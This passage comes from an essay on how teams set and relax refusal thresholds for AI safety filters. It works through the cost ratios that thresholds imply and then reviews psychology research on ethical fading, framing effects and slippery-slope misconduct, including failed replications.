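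Medical statisticians read a treatment threshold as a judgment of how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) explains that a doctor who treats patients once their risk of a disease reaches 5% is treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), a man whose threshold for a biopsy is a 20% risk of prostate cancer considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Medicine has had a version of the formula behind these ratios since 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that people choosing thresholds have generally not relied on it. A common recommendation is to use a threshold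 of 50%, which treats both errors as equally bad.

Strictly, *R* and *H* are each the loss from the wrong decision minus the loss from the right one. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) gives the formula in this fuller form for a device that detects irregular heartbeats. For a filter, *H* is small if people who get blocked can easily find the same answer elsewhere, because blocking them prevents little harm. So the disengaged engineer's excuse, "it's all on the internet", can also be a good argument if somebody has checked that it's true.

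The fuller form also makes it easier to count something twice. Elkan warns against measuring some costs from one baseline and some from another. For example, a team doubles *R* if it counts a user's annoyance as a cost of refusing and the same user's satisfaction as a benefit of answering. If *H* was 19 times the original *R*, the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.095, even though nobody has changed their mind about the costs.

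A recalibration leaves the implied cost ratio where it was. A relaxation lowers it, or narrows what counts as harm.

### Fifteen small steps

Imagine a team that raises its threshold by 0.01 every month for fifteen months, with calibrated scores and the same definition of harm throughout.

| Steps taken | Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Cut made by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 19.0 | – |
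| 1 | 0.06 | 15.7 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 7.8% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 6.2% |

At the start, the team was willing to refuse up to 19 harmless requests to stop one harmful one, but by the end it would refuse no more than four. That limit fell by 79%, although no single step cut it by a fifth or more.

The log would contain fifteen unremarkable entries, each recording a rise of 0.01. But these equal steps reduce the ratio by different amounts, from 3.3 for the first to less than 0.3 for the last. The effect is larger still at lower thresholds, where a filter against the worst harms ought to be set. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the ratio from 99 to 49, which roughly halves the weight the team gives to a catastrophe.

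Four may still be the right ratio, and 19 may have been far too cautious. But this team never had to propose going from 19 to 4 and give its reasons, which a team that wanted that change could have done in the first month.

### Harder cases

A fall in refusals does not prove a relaxation, because the team may have switched to a better classifier. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones were almost uncorrelated. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B had lower rates of 11.1% and 0.3%. A team that replaced a filter that performed like Airavata with one that performed like Llama-3-8B would have done nothing wrong, because both rates would fall.

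If a classifier improves and the team gives missed harms the same weight relative to wrongful refusals, both errors will usually fall. If the team instead holds missed harms at the old level and takes the entire improvement as fewer wrongful refusals, it can truthfully announce that safety is no worse, but it will usually have lowered the relative weight it gives to missed harms. This is a mild relaxation, and quite possibly a good one, but the team is still choosing how to use the improvement.

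A change in who uses the product can require a large recalibration of the cut-off with no change in values. Elkan proves a formula for updating probabilities when the base rate changes. Suppose a filter learned its scores on traffic in which 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, and a company now uses it for a group in which the figure is 1 in 10,000. Each score now overstates the odds of harm about tenfold. To keep the ratio at 19, the team would need to raise the cut-off on the old scores from 0.05 to about 0.345, a much bigger move than the fifteen steps combined.

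A team can also relax its standard without changing the threshold, which is more worrying. If word gets around that a product is useful for fraud and the share of harmful requests rises tenfold, a team that leaves its cut-off at 0.05 has let its ratio fall from 19 to about 1.9. Because the cut-off didn't change, the log has no entry for anyone to dispute.

Kaivanto and Steel use a tuberculosis example to show how much the base rate matters. They apply the same rather weak test in different places and always treat a missed case as 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people in the United States but 78% in Lusaka province in Zambia, where the disease was far more common. Someone who compared only these two error rates might wrongly conclude that American doctors cared less about tuberculosis.

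Elkan's formula assumes that harmless requests look the same in both groups, and that harmful ones do too. This assumption could easily fail for a safety filter. Professional virologists presumably send fewer malicious requests than the public, but their harmless ones look much more alarming. A team that opens its product to virologists should therefore measure again instead of relying on the formula.

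Narrowing the definition of harm, as in the earlier example of the weapons policy, is a relaxation even if the retrained filter's scores match the new definition perfectly. The threshold is still 0.05, and the team still weighs one harm as heavily as 19 wrongful refusals, but fewer things now count as harms. Anthropic defines a false positive as a filter firing on content outside its scope, so when the scope shrinks, blocking the same request can change from a success to an error. The simplest check is to grade the old and new filters against both sets of rules. Sometimes the old rules were silly, and the relaxation corrects them. Some changes don't fit a single label. Anthropic's August revision of its biology filter, for example, introduced new rules, retrained the filter and shrank the safety margin.

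Moving a safeguard to another layer is harder to judge, because the ratio has to be assessed for the whole system. Suppose a company adds a second filter that stops three quarters of the harmful requests that get past the first, and hardly any harmless ones. A miss by the first filter now does a quarter of the damage on average, so the team can lower that filter's ratio from 19 to 4.75, which means raising its threshold to about 0.17, and still give people's safety the same weight as before. But the second filter must also stop three quarters of the particular requests that the first will now let through, and it may not if the two filters are similar enough to miss the same ones. A team that assumes the second filter will catch these requests, without testing whether it does, has relaxed the safeguard even if it hoped to transfer it.

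Finally, many relaxations are right. Vickers and colleagues think that men's thresholds for a prostate biopsy plausibly range from 10% to 40%. A man with a 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, while a man with a 40% threshold treats it as only 1.5 times as bad, and nobody thinks the second man is behaving badly. Similarly, a company might launch a filter that treats answering a harmful request as 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, because it fears that the model's answers would help poisoners. If testing then shows that the answers provide nothing beyond what is in a school textbook, the company should relax the filter. It should also record the change as "relaxed" in the log, since the textbook comparison is a reason that somebody can later check.

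### When the scores are not probabilities

This arithmetic assumes calibrated scores, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes of cost-based thresholds in general. It isn't enough for a score to rank requests by how suspicious they are. Safety filters have often been poorly calibrated. Every filter that Liu and colleagues tested had an average calibration error above 10%, mostly from overconfidence, and WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. Newer filters are not uniformly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents one with an average error of 8.75%, but reports that Qwen3Guard, among the best at sorting safe content from unsafe, gave less reliable probabilities.

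Some filters barely give a usable score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a filter that gives its verdict directly with one that reasons first. The direct filter had a calibration error of 4.3%, while the reasoning filter put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Moving the reasoning filter's cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 would change almost nothing, so it would be unreasonable to accuse whoever moved it of cutting a cost ratio from 19 to 4.

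An implausible ratio can be a sign that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. In the earlier example, the analyst's colleagues raised a cut-off from 0.50 to 0.70. If their scores had been calibrated, this would have meant treating one wrongful refusal as worse than two missed harms. Hardly anyone who works on safety believes that, so the scores were probably not calibrated.

When a filter's scores are unreliable, a team can have people label a sample of the requests that the change would newly let through, then divide the number of harmless requests by the number of harmful ones. The change makes sense only for someone who thinks letting through one harmful request is less bad than refusing that many harmless ones. In the earlier example of a million requests, the ratio was about 140. Because harmful requests are rare, a labeled sample of 200 in that example would probably contain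 only one or two, and finding one instead of two would roughly double the ratio.

Counting also works for written policies and refusal training, which have no threshold to put in the formula. Staff can run the same requests through the old and new versions and label the ones where the outcome changed. The labelers need a definition of harm that doesn't come from the new policy, or they will agree with that policy by default.

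Severity is harder to account for. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment, so the right threshold differs for each payment. If one filter covers both insults and explosives, a single cut-off applies the same ratio to both, which cannot be right. Separate filters for separate topics help, but a team could still keep its ratio at 19 all year while the harms it missed became more severe, such as poisonings instead of pranks.

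### Thoughtless tightening

The cost ratio implied by a threshold may not reflect anyone's opinion. Kaivanto and Steel discuss "reverse engineering" the values in a threshold, but stress that these are the values that would justify it, which may not be why people chose it. They might have picked it out of habit or convenience. A team whose threshold implies a ratio of 4 may never have discussed whether a missed harm is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and its members might be appalled to learn that their threshold implies this.

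So finding a relaxation does not establish ethical fading, which depends on whether the people deciding considered the moral cost. Fading can happen just as easily when they tighten a filter. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot explained how to pick a lock, and by the evening the team has dropped its threshold from 0.05 to 0.02, raising the ratio from 19 to 49. If the only question in the meeting was whether this would prevent another story, nobody was thinking about the locked-out tenant or the burglary victim. A recalibration that faithfully preserves the ratio can also involve fading, if no one ever thought about that ratio.

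### Learning or normalization

A long run of relaxations might mean that a company is learning its fears were exaggerated, or it might be normalization of deviance, in which each uneventful month makes the next relaxation easier to approve. The cost ratios would look the same in both cases.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, would expect a company's policy revisions to follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. To test this, they propose collecting successive versions of companies' published safety frameworks and model documentation, coding whether each revision is stricter or looser, and comparing the revision dates with those of safety incidents and competitive events. They would expect normalization to make the wording more permissive and further entrench clauses that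 allow for competition, whereas learning would lead companies to qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds.

The same idea could apply to an internal log. If a cut-off goes up a week after reviewers find that most of the blocked chemistry questions came from homework, the change looks like learning. It looks like normalization if it instead comes a week after a rival launches a more permissive model and no one has run a new test.

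Barkett and colleagues call this a "partial discriminator" and have not yet tried it. One problem is that a rival's launch can itself be safety information. If the rival's model gives everyone the same dangerous answers, blocking them in one's own model prevents less harm, and a lower ratio may be justified. A company under pressure can also commission a test whenever it wants a reason to loosen a threshold, and the dates would then make the change look like learning.

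At least for filters, the direction of a threshold change is probably less useful than its timing for judging whether it is a recalibration or a relaxation. A company that deliberately launches with an overly broad filter, as Anthropic did for biology, should be expected to loosen it as evidence comes in. The team's response to bad test results would be more informative. If it is really learning, it should sometimes get such results and tighten the filter again.

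## Whether a technical or business frame hides the ethics of a choice

Even clearly relaxing a safeguard does not show that an engineer had lost sight of the harm. The argument about fading assumes that describing a choice in technical or commercial terms changes what people do by hiding the ethics. Psychologists have reasonable evidence that descriptions change behavior. They have much less evidence that descriptions do this by hiding the ethics, largely because few of their experiments measured what participants noticed.

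Rees and colleagues treat the frame, meaning the kind of decision people think they are making, as the core of ethical fading. They argue that if ethical considerations are not part of the frame, even someone who values behaving well will not apply them.

### A small fine can backfire

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) tested this idea in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, five years before they named ethical fading. Participants played manufacturers in an industry that emitted toxic gas. The industry had agreed to run expensive equipment that limited the emissions, in order to head off legislation. Some participants faced a modest fine if they broke the agreement, and others faced no penalty.

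In the first two of three studies, participants cooperated less when they faced a small fine than when they faced none. The second study suggested that this was because the fine led people to see a business decision rather than an ethical one. They could work out whether polluting was worth the fine, instead of deciding whether to keep a promise about toxic gas.

This evidence is unusually direct because Tenbrunsel and Messick looked at how people saw the decision as well as what they did. But it doesn't show that participants failed to see the ethical issue. A participant can call something a business decision while knowing that the gas is toxic, and someone who wants to pollute has a reason to prefer that description.

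The fine may also have changed what participants expected of the other manufacturers. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a review of research on sanctions, argues that punishing uncooperative behavior undermines trust in other people's motives. If the industry needs fines, other factories are presumably tempted to cheat, and there is less point in running your own equipment if everyone else pollutes. Someone could reason this way while fully aware that the choice is an ethical one.

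Later work suggests that sanctions don't always push people toward a business frame. In *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, Sooy (2016) gave 480 experienced participants either a version of the factory scenario or one about disclosing bad news before a company sold shares to the public. All of them faced a penalty for breaking the rules, but Sooy varied its size, whether it fell on the manager or the firm, and whether the offender had to admit fault. Managers who would personally have to admit fault were more likely to see an ethical choice than managers who would only have to pay, and they complied more often. The dissertation had no group without sanctions, so it did not retest the original finding that a weak fine is worse than none, and no direct replication of that finding seems to have appeared.

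A limit on missed harms could plausibly work like the weak fine. If a company allows a filter to miss 5% of harmful requests, a team whose filter misses 4% may treat another percentage point as acceptable and stop asking whether the extra harm is justified. This is only an analogy, since a limit is not a fine and a filter team is not choosing whether to keep a promise.

### The name of the game

An even smaller change in wording can affect behavior. In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli military pilots play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more in a round by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The payoffs were the same for everyone, but half the players in each group heard a name for the game that suggested competition and the stock market, and the other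 half heard one that suggested community.

Players of the "Wall Street Game" were far less likely to cooperate than players of the "Community Game", and most of them finished with fewer points, according to a teaching note from Mitchell Hamline (2024), a law school. People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but they badly underestimated the effect of the name, and the players' reputations did not show who would cooperate. If the same were true of filter teams, a manager's personal knowledge of the staff would be a poor guide to whether they would cut corners.

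The words for individual moves may also matter. In a 1997 experiment that Rees and colleagues describe, Larrick and Blount presented the same bargaining game in two ways. Players were more generous, and more willing to take a bad deal, when their move was called "claiming" a share than when it was called "accepting or rejecting" an offer.

But a game's name is also a clue about the other player. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may expect betrayal and betray first to protect themselves. They worry about betrayal because they have noticed that it is nasty. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could let one player see the other's move before choosing. If the name works only by changing what people expect, it should then have no effect on that player's choice.

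People can also take a frame as a cue for how to behave, even when it hides nothing. Weber, Kopelman and Messick propose in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* that people facing such choices ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" On this view, people who hear "Wall Street" conclude that a person like them competes. An engineer who hears "calibration" might similarly conclude that her job is to meet the numerical target and that someone else handles the consequences. She would know about the harm but think it was outside her role, so reminding her of it would achieve little.

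Some related findings have failed to replicate. FORRT, an organization that keeps an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2026 to reproduce a bribery experiment from *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*, a 2016 paper on moral frames. It also lists a failed replication in 2025 of *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, a study of how irrelevant details sway people's judgments of unethical acts. One failed replication does not disprove a finding, and neither experiment used the Wall Street label. Still, these failures are a reason to expect the true effects of moral framing to be smaller and less dependable than the famous examples suggest.

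### What people think about in a business frame

The most useful recent work on the mechanism is *It's Just Business* by Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021). They first showed that a business frame made people misrepresent more than an ethical frame did. They then found that people in the business frame weighed costs and benefits more, showed less concern for others and thought more concretely. In a final set of studies, they increased or reduced misrepresentation by manipulating these three habits of thought.

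When the researchers tried one of their manipulations on 100 people online, coders who read the responses found the same three differences. Less concern for others is fairly close to what ethical fading predicts, because the decision maker pays less attention to the people who might get hurt. The other two are harder to interpret. A careful person would set a refusal threshold by weighing costs and benefits, provided that the costs include missed harms. This would become a problem if the calculation left people out.

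Comparing a business frame with an ethical one also doesn't show which frame causes any difference in people's responses. It is ethical fading only if the business frame pushes out concern for others, but people may think little about others by default until the ethical frame prompts them to.

The researchers had also expected people in a business frame to focus more on themselves, but they dropped this idea when their early studies did not support it. The result casts some doubt on the earlier suggestion by Rees and colleagues that large prizes cause fading by making negotiators focus on themselves. If fading does not depend on self-focus, the theory may apply better to threshold work, where personal gain plays little part.

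### Losses and deadlines

Filter teams often work to a target, so a refusal rate that is too high can feel like a loss. People generally try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018, *Gains, Losses, and Judges*). In *Bounded Ethicality*, Kern and Chugh (2009) asked whether people would also behave less ethically to avoid a loss.

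Researchers ran three experiments in which they told some participants they had a 25% chance of gaining something and others that they had a 75% chance of losing it, which are the same odds. In the first experiment, they asked 55 undergraduates how likely they would be to hire a consultant to get inside information on a competitor. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.66 for the loss wording and 3.77 for the gain wording.

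In the second experiment, 92 part-time MBA students negotiated the sale of a family property in pairs. The family wanted the property put to a tasteful use, but the buyer's agent was secretly working for a developer of high-rise hotels. About 65% of buyer's agents with the loss wording lied to or misled the seller about the plan, compared with 33% of those with the gain wording.

The third experiment added time pressure. Its 93 participants imagined selling a stereo and rated how likely they would be to invent a rival offer. Participants told to answer quickly gave an average rating of 5.46 with the loss wording and 3.88 with the gain wording. The wording made no reliable difference among those told to take their time. Kern and Chugh concluded that the effect is automatic and that deliberation removes it.

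That result would be encouraging for anyone who wants to slow down launch-week decisions, but it is statistically fragile. The test of whether time pressure changed the effect of the wording had only about 23 people in each group and gave a p-value of about 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The first experiment's p-value was just above the cut-off, at about 0.052. Haste alone may not matter much either. In a separate check with 162 people, instructions to hurry or to take time made no difference to their ethical choices.

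The general effect of gains and losses on risky choices is better supported. FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* records a successful 2026 replication with 1,697 people. But that experiment tested risk-taking, so it can't show that a loss makes people lie.

Rees and colleagues suggest that ethical fading explains Kern and Chugh's results, because people facing a loss automatically focus on reducing it. However, buyers given the loss wording in the property negotiation not only lied more than the other buyers but also rated themselves as more dishonest afterwards (3.52 against 1.48 on a ten-point scale), so at least some of them apparently knew what they had done. The questionnaire may have made them realize it, but people who remember their own behavior too favorably, as the three-phase model predicts, should have rated themselves as less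 dishonest.

### Where people look when the answer is unclear

Eye tracking lets researchers study attention without asking people about it. Pittarello, Leib, Gordon-Hecker and Shalvi used it in *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots* (2015). Participants saw six dice on a screen and had to report the number on the one closest to a target. Some earned more for reporting a higher number, whether or not it was right, while others earned money for accuracy.

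PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants had to report the number on the die closest to a target. They were correct about 84% of the time when higher reports paid more and about 90% of the time when accuracy did. The accuracy group's errors show that the task was hard even for people with no reason to cheat. The other group's errors were self-serving, since people were more likely to report the second-closest die when its number was higher. In those cases they spent relatively more time looking at that die and less at the correct one. A second experiment found more of these self-serving errors when the target was almost midway between two dice.

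Pittarello, Frătescu and Mathôt found the same basic pattern in *Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty*, where they replaced the dice with digits and a jittery pointer that leaned slightly toward the wrong digit. Across two experiments, one of them preregistered, participants often made mistakes that earned them money and rarely made ones that cost them money. As the title indicates, how much something stood out on the screen also affected ethical blind spots and honesty.

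These experiments come closer than most to observing a failure of attention, but a participant who stares at the tempting six may have failed to register the correct two, or may be deciding whether she can get away with reporting the six. *I can see it in your eyes* used gaze and pupil size to test both possibilities, and found physiological evidence both of biased perception and of people noticing their own dishonesty. The framework in *Self-Serving Justifications* treats much of ordinary people's wrongdoing as intentional, with excuses that let them feel moral anyway. This is closer to moral disengagement than to fading.

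The part of this research on ambiguity is probably the most relevant to threshold work. Staff who grade borderline requests often face something like a target midway between two dice. A question about how a toxin damages cells could come from a student or a poisoner, and a grader who knows that the launch depends on today's results has some reason to see a student. If graders are doing this, their labels should shift toward "harmless" on borderline cases when a launch is close, and hardly change on obvious ones. A company could check this with its existing records.

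### A moral reminder that did not work

If people cheat because they aren't thinking about ethics, reminding them of it should reduce cheating. The best-known evidence that it does comes from a 2008 study by Mazar, Amir and Ariely. They asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then gave them four minutes to find pairs of numbers adding up to exactly 10 in a series of grids. Some participants tore out and kept the page with their work, so they could exaggerate their scores without anyone knowing. In this group, those who had recalled the books reported solving an average of 4.22 grids, compared with 2.77 for those who had recalled the Commandments, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. The reminder seemed to eliminate cheating.

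Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people. They fixed the method in advance, and the original researchers approved it. The main analysis covered the 4,674 people in the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria or had an approved exception.

| Average number of grids reported or solved | Original | Replication |
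|---|---|---|
| Could cheat, recalled books | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Could cheat, recalled Commandments | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| Could not cheat, recalled books | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Could not cheat, recalled Commandments | 3.12 | 3.20 |

People who could cheat reported slightly more solved grids after recalling the Commandments. The weighted difference across laboratories was 0.11 grids, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. A reduction close to the original 1.45 is therefore very unlikely. None of the 19 laboratories found a statistically significant reduction, and the results did not depend on how religious the participants were.

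The replication is less useful as a test of reminders because there was little cheating to prevent. Among people who recalled books, those who could cheat reported only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, and the confidence interval included zero. Verschuere and colleagues found a larger gap of 0.56 when they compared reported scores with verified ones, as the original study had done. But some of that gap may come from participants who failed to circle their answers, and on this measure the gap was larger, at 0.83, among people who recalled the Commandments.

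So the experiment removes the main reason to expect much from a general reminder, such as a values statement at the top of a change request or a poster about responsibility above the filter team's desks. It does not prove that no reminder can work. The finding matters because, as Verschuere and colleagues note, a set of policy recommendations made to President Obama cited the original result as a critical building block.

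A specific prompt can give an engineer information that a general reminder does not. She learns nothing new from "Remember our commitment to safety", but she may not know that "this change will let through about 50 more harmful requests a day". The failed replication is not evidence against giving people facts. But if the specific prompt works, that may be because she lacked the number, which can be explained without a theory of ethical fading.

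### From the laboratory to the dashboard

None of these experiments tested technical language. They varied fines, names, odds, dice and commandments. The concern about filter teams is that words like "false negative" and "recalibrate" make harm sound like a statistical matter. This effect could depend on the reader. A biosecurity specialist may vividly picture the harm a false negative in a pathogen filter could cause, while someone who joined from the advertising team last month may see only a number to reduce.

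Unlike a change of frame, a dashboard can also leave out relevant facts. Players of the Wall Street and Community games saw the same payoffs, and only the game's name changed. A filter team sees refusals and complaints at once, but sees missed harms late or never. An engineer who thinks hard about ethics could still loosen the filter too far because they don't know about the harms it misses. Dashboards would therefore be a concern even if every framing experiment turned out to be wrong.

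Fading would make this problem worse if the engineer also stopped noticing that something was missing. In the dice experiments, people looked less at the inconvenient number, even though it was on the screen. Many dashboards may not show such a number at all, so nothing prompts her to look for one. Showing an estimate of missed harms as prominently as the refusal rate seems sensible on either account, though a rough estimate could give the team false confidence.

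The objection about beliefs applies inside companies too. A reviewer who sees a change called a "recalibration" learns that its author expects quick approval, and anyone who hears that "our competitors have already loosened theirs" learns that restraint may achieve little. Staff who respond to these signals may be making a reasonable guess about what others will do. An experiment could separate this from fading by showing two groups of staff the same proposal, the move from setting A to setting B in the earlier example. One group would read that the false negative rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the other that 50 more harmful requests a day will get an answer. The researchers would ask each person what they had considered, whether they would approve the change and whether they thought their colleagues would. If fading is occurring, the first group should mention the harm less and approve the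 change more often, even among people with the same expectations of their colleagues.

The stakes also differ. Participants in the grid experiment cheated for a chance at $10 per grid, and the only possible loss was to the research budget. Threshold staff may pay more attention because a mistake could help someone poison a family. But the pressure to launch is also much stronger than the temptation of $10, and the family is hypothetical on the day of the decision. The experiments also mostly involved lies, which participants could recognize as wrong if they thought about it. Threshold staff have no such obvious rule, since loosening the filter is often the right thing to do.

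The most serious objection is that companies hire threshold staff as specialists to think about harm. A fine may easily distract a student who has never considered toxic emissions, but a person who has spent five years working on biological weapons is presumably harder to distract from their dangers. Some evidence suggests that experience does not give full protection. Kern and Chugh cite a 1993 study in which professional tax preparers were more willing to sign a return with a large, questionable deduction when they were trying to keep a client than when trying to win one. Pilots also responded to the name of a game, but a game about points is a poor test of how they treat safety.

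Research on bankers is less supportive. A widely publicized study reported that thinking about their jobs made bankers less honest, but PsyPost's *Banking culture may not necessarily have a corrosive effect on honesty* reports that a later attempt did not find the same effect. Only two of the 27 institutions approached for the later study took part, and the researchers suspected that only banks confident in their own culture had agreed. Experiments on filter teams will probably have the same problem, because the AI companies most likely to agree are those that expect to look good.

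## Whether small steps pass where one large step would be stopped

Framing experiments mostly test one decision at a time, but threshold staff make a long series of decisions, and each proposal starts from the setting the last one left. If Tenbrunsel and Messick are right about the slippery slope, a company's reviewers could approve in small steps a threshold they would have rejected as a single change. The first experiment to test the idea used jars of pennies, and one of its two authors no longer stands by it.

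### The pennies in the jar

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people who police others become more lenient when the misconduct grows slowly. In their first study, 76 participants, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen. In the part that tested this idea, each participant acted as an auditor for 16 rounds, approving or rejecting an estimate of the money in the jar each time. The experimenters supplied the estimates, but for all the participants knew, someone else in the room had made them. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

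The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that were accurate for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in round 11 and stayed there. The other half saw estimates that climbed by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups saw identical estimates from then on, so they differed only in what they had seen before.

Participants had a reason to be lenient, because they earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. But a computer checked one estimate in ten at random, and anyone who had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10% lost $5. A participant who knowingly approved a false $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and lost an average of 50 cents in fines, for an expected gain of about six cents.

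| Round | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |
| All six | 52% | 24% |

Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved more than twice as many of the inflated estimates as those who saw a sudden jump. In the sudden-jump group, approval rose from 3% at first to 37% by the last round, perhaps, as Gino and Bazerman suggest, because people got used to the higher estimates or started to doubt their own judgment. It is harder to explain why only 26% of the gradual group approved in round 11, when the estimate rose by about 40 cents as usual, while 61% approved a round later. The photograph in round 11 may have looked emptier than the rest.

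Even at face value, these results are not entirely about ethics. In the paper's fourth study, 65 people earned $1 for each correct verdict, so they had no reason to approve an inflated estimate. Those who saw a gradual rise still approved 19% of the inflated estimates, compared with 3% for those who saw a jump. These look like honest mistakes, because the gradual group had not seen the ten accurate rounds that showed the other group what $10 in pennies looks like. A reviewer who has watched a filter get slightly worse every month might likewise have no clear idea of what a good one looks like. That reviewer may be acting in good faith and needs better information.

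### What became of the result

Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper in a statement dated February 25, 2025, on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original results, so he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He added that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

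According to The Atlantic, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four other papers. She has consistently denied wrongdoing.

A failed replication is not evidence of misconduct, since honest results fail to replicate all the time. Bazerman's statement gives no figures, so it leaves open whether the effect disappeared or just turned out much smaller. But he can't recheck the original data either, and the 52% and 24% are no longer safe to cite as evidence of how anyone behaves. Without them, there is very little evidence that reviewers on a filter team would miss a decline because it was slow. (The failed replication of *Nameless+harmless=blameless* that FORRT lists is a separate matter. Li and colleagues were repeating a study that Gino and Bazerman had published with Shu in 2010, so it doesn't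 count as a second failure for the jars.)

### When people drift themselves

An engineer who proposes a change is judging her own conduct, so she may have more reason to be lenient than a reviewer judging someone else's proposal. Researchers have also tested this situation, and their results conflict.

Welsh and colleagues, in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their experiments, in which 73 students solved math problems for cash. Some could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Others earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per answer in the third. The rest could earn $0.25 per answer in the first round and more in each later round.

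That leaves only about two dozen students in each group. The groups also differed in more than the size of the steps. Students on the rising scale had paid rounds in which to practice cheating, whereas those who went from nothing to $2.50 had no reason to cheat until the third round. Practice could be how a slippery slope works, with the first small offense making the next one easier, but then the steps wouldn't need to be small. An engineer who had already loosened a filter five times would find the sixth time easier even if all six changes were large.

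Köbis and colleagues found in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) that people were more likely to jump into serious corruption than to slide into it. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes one of their four studies, in which 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding for a project. Some players could invite a public official on a private vacation straight away. The others could first invite the official to a banquet and offer the vacation later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, the banquet gave players an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds and the vacation gave them one in all of them, but both routes cost the same in total.

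The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times as high when players could go straight to the vacation. This does not mean that 4.82 times as many players did it. If 20% of players on the gradual route had paid for the vacation, for example, about 55% on the abrupt route would have done so.

One possible explanation is that a player who starts with the banquet has to decide to do wrong twice, while a player who goes straight to the vacation has to decide only once. People may find one bad act easier to live with than a series. If so, small steps would slow down an engineer who knows she is trading away safety to please her manager. She would have to write a misleading log entry every month instead of once, and each month would give her another chance to reconsider.

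This suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of results. A banquet for an official about to award a contract is fairly obviously a bribe, even if a small one. A slippery slope may need steps that each look innocent, and many threshold changes do look innocent and often are. But this explanation is a guess made after the fact, and Welsh's students presumably also knew that cheating on a math test for money was wrong.

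A brain-imaging experiment by Garrett and colleagues (2016) appears to show dishonesty growing gradually. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on a brain region best known for its role in emotion, describes the method. Participants estimated the money in pictured jars of pennies over several rounds, and the pay gave them reasons to answer inaccurately, sometimes for their own benefit and sometimes for an associate's. Dishonesty that benefited the participant grew over the rounds, while the amygdala's response to it shrank. A drop in the response from one round to the next predicted a bigger lie in the round after.

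The amygdala reacts to many things, and its response can also weaken because a task has become familiar, so the falling response is not clear evidence of a weakening conscience. The experiment also did not compare gradual with abrupt temptation. People escalated on their own, so we can't tell whether they would have refused a big lie at the start. The escalation was in lies that earned the liar money, whereas engineers rarely earn extra money by changing a threshold.

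### Failing to notice, or noticing and excusing

Even when a series of small steps does pass, ethical fading may not be the reason. Staff may not notice the change, or they may notice it and have an excuse for it.

Gino and Bazerman tried to show that their participants had not noticed. In their third study, 148 people completed word fragments such as "CH" followed by three blanks, which could become "cheat" or "chime". People who had seen a gradual rise came up with fewer words about unethical behavior than people who had seen a jump, 0.96 against 1.34 on average. They also reached each verdict faster, in 5.63 seconds against 7.38. Gino and Bazerman treat both results as signs that part of the process was unconscious.

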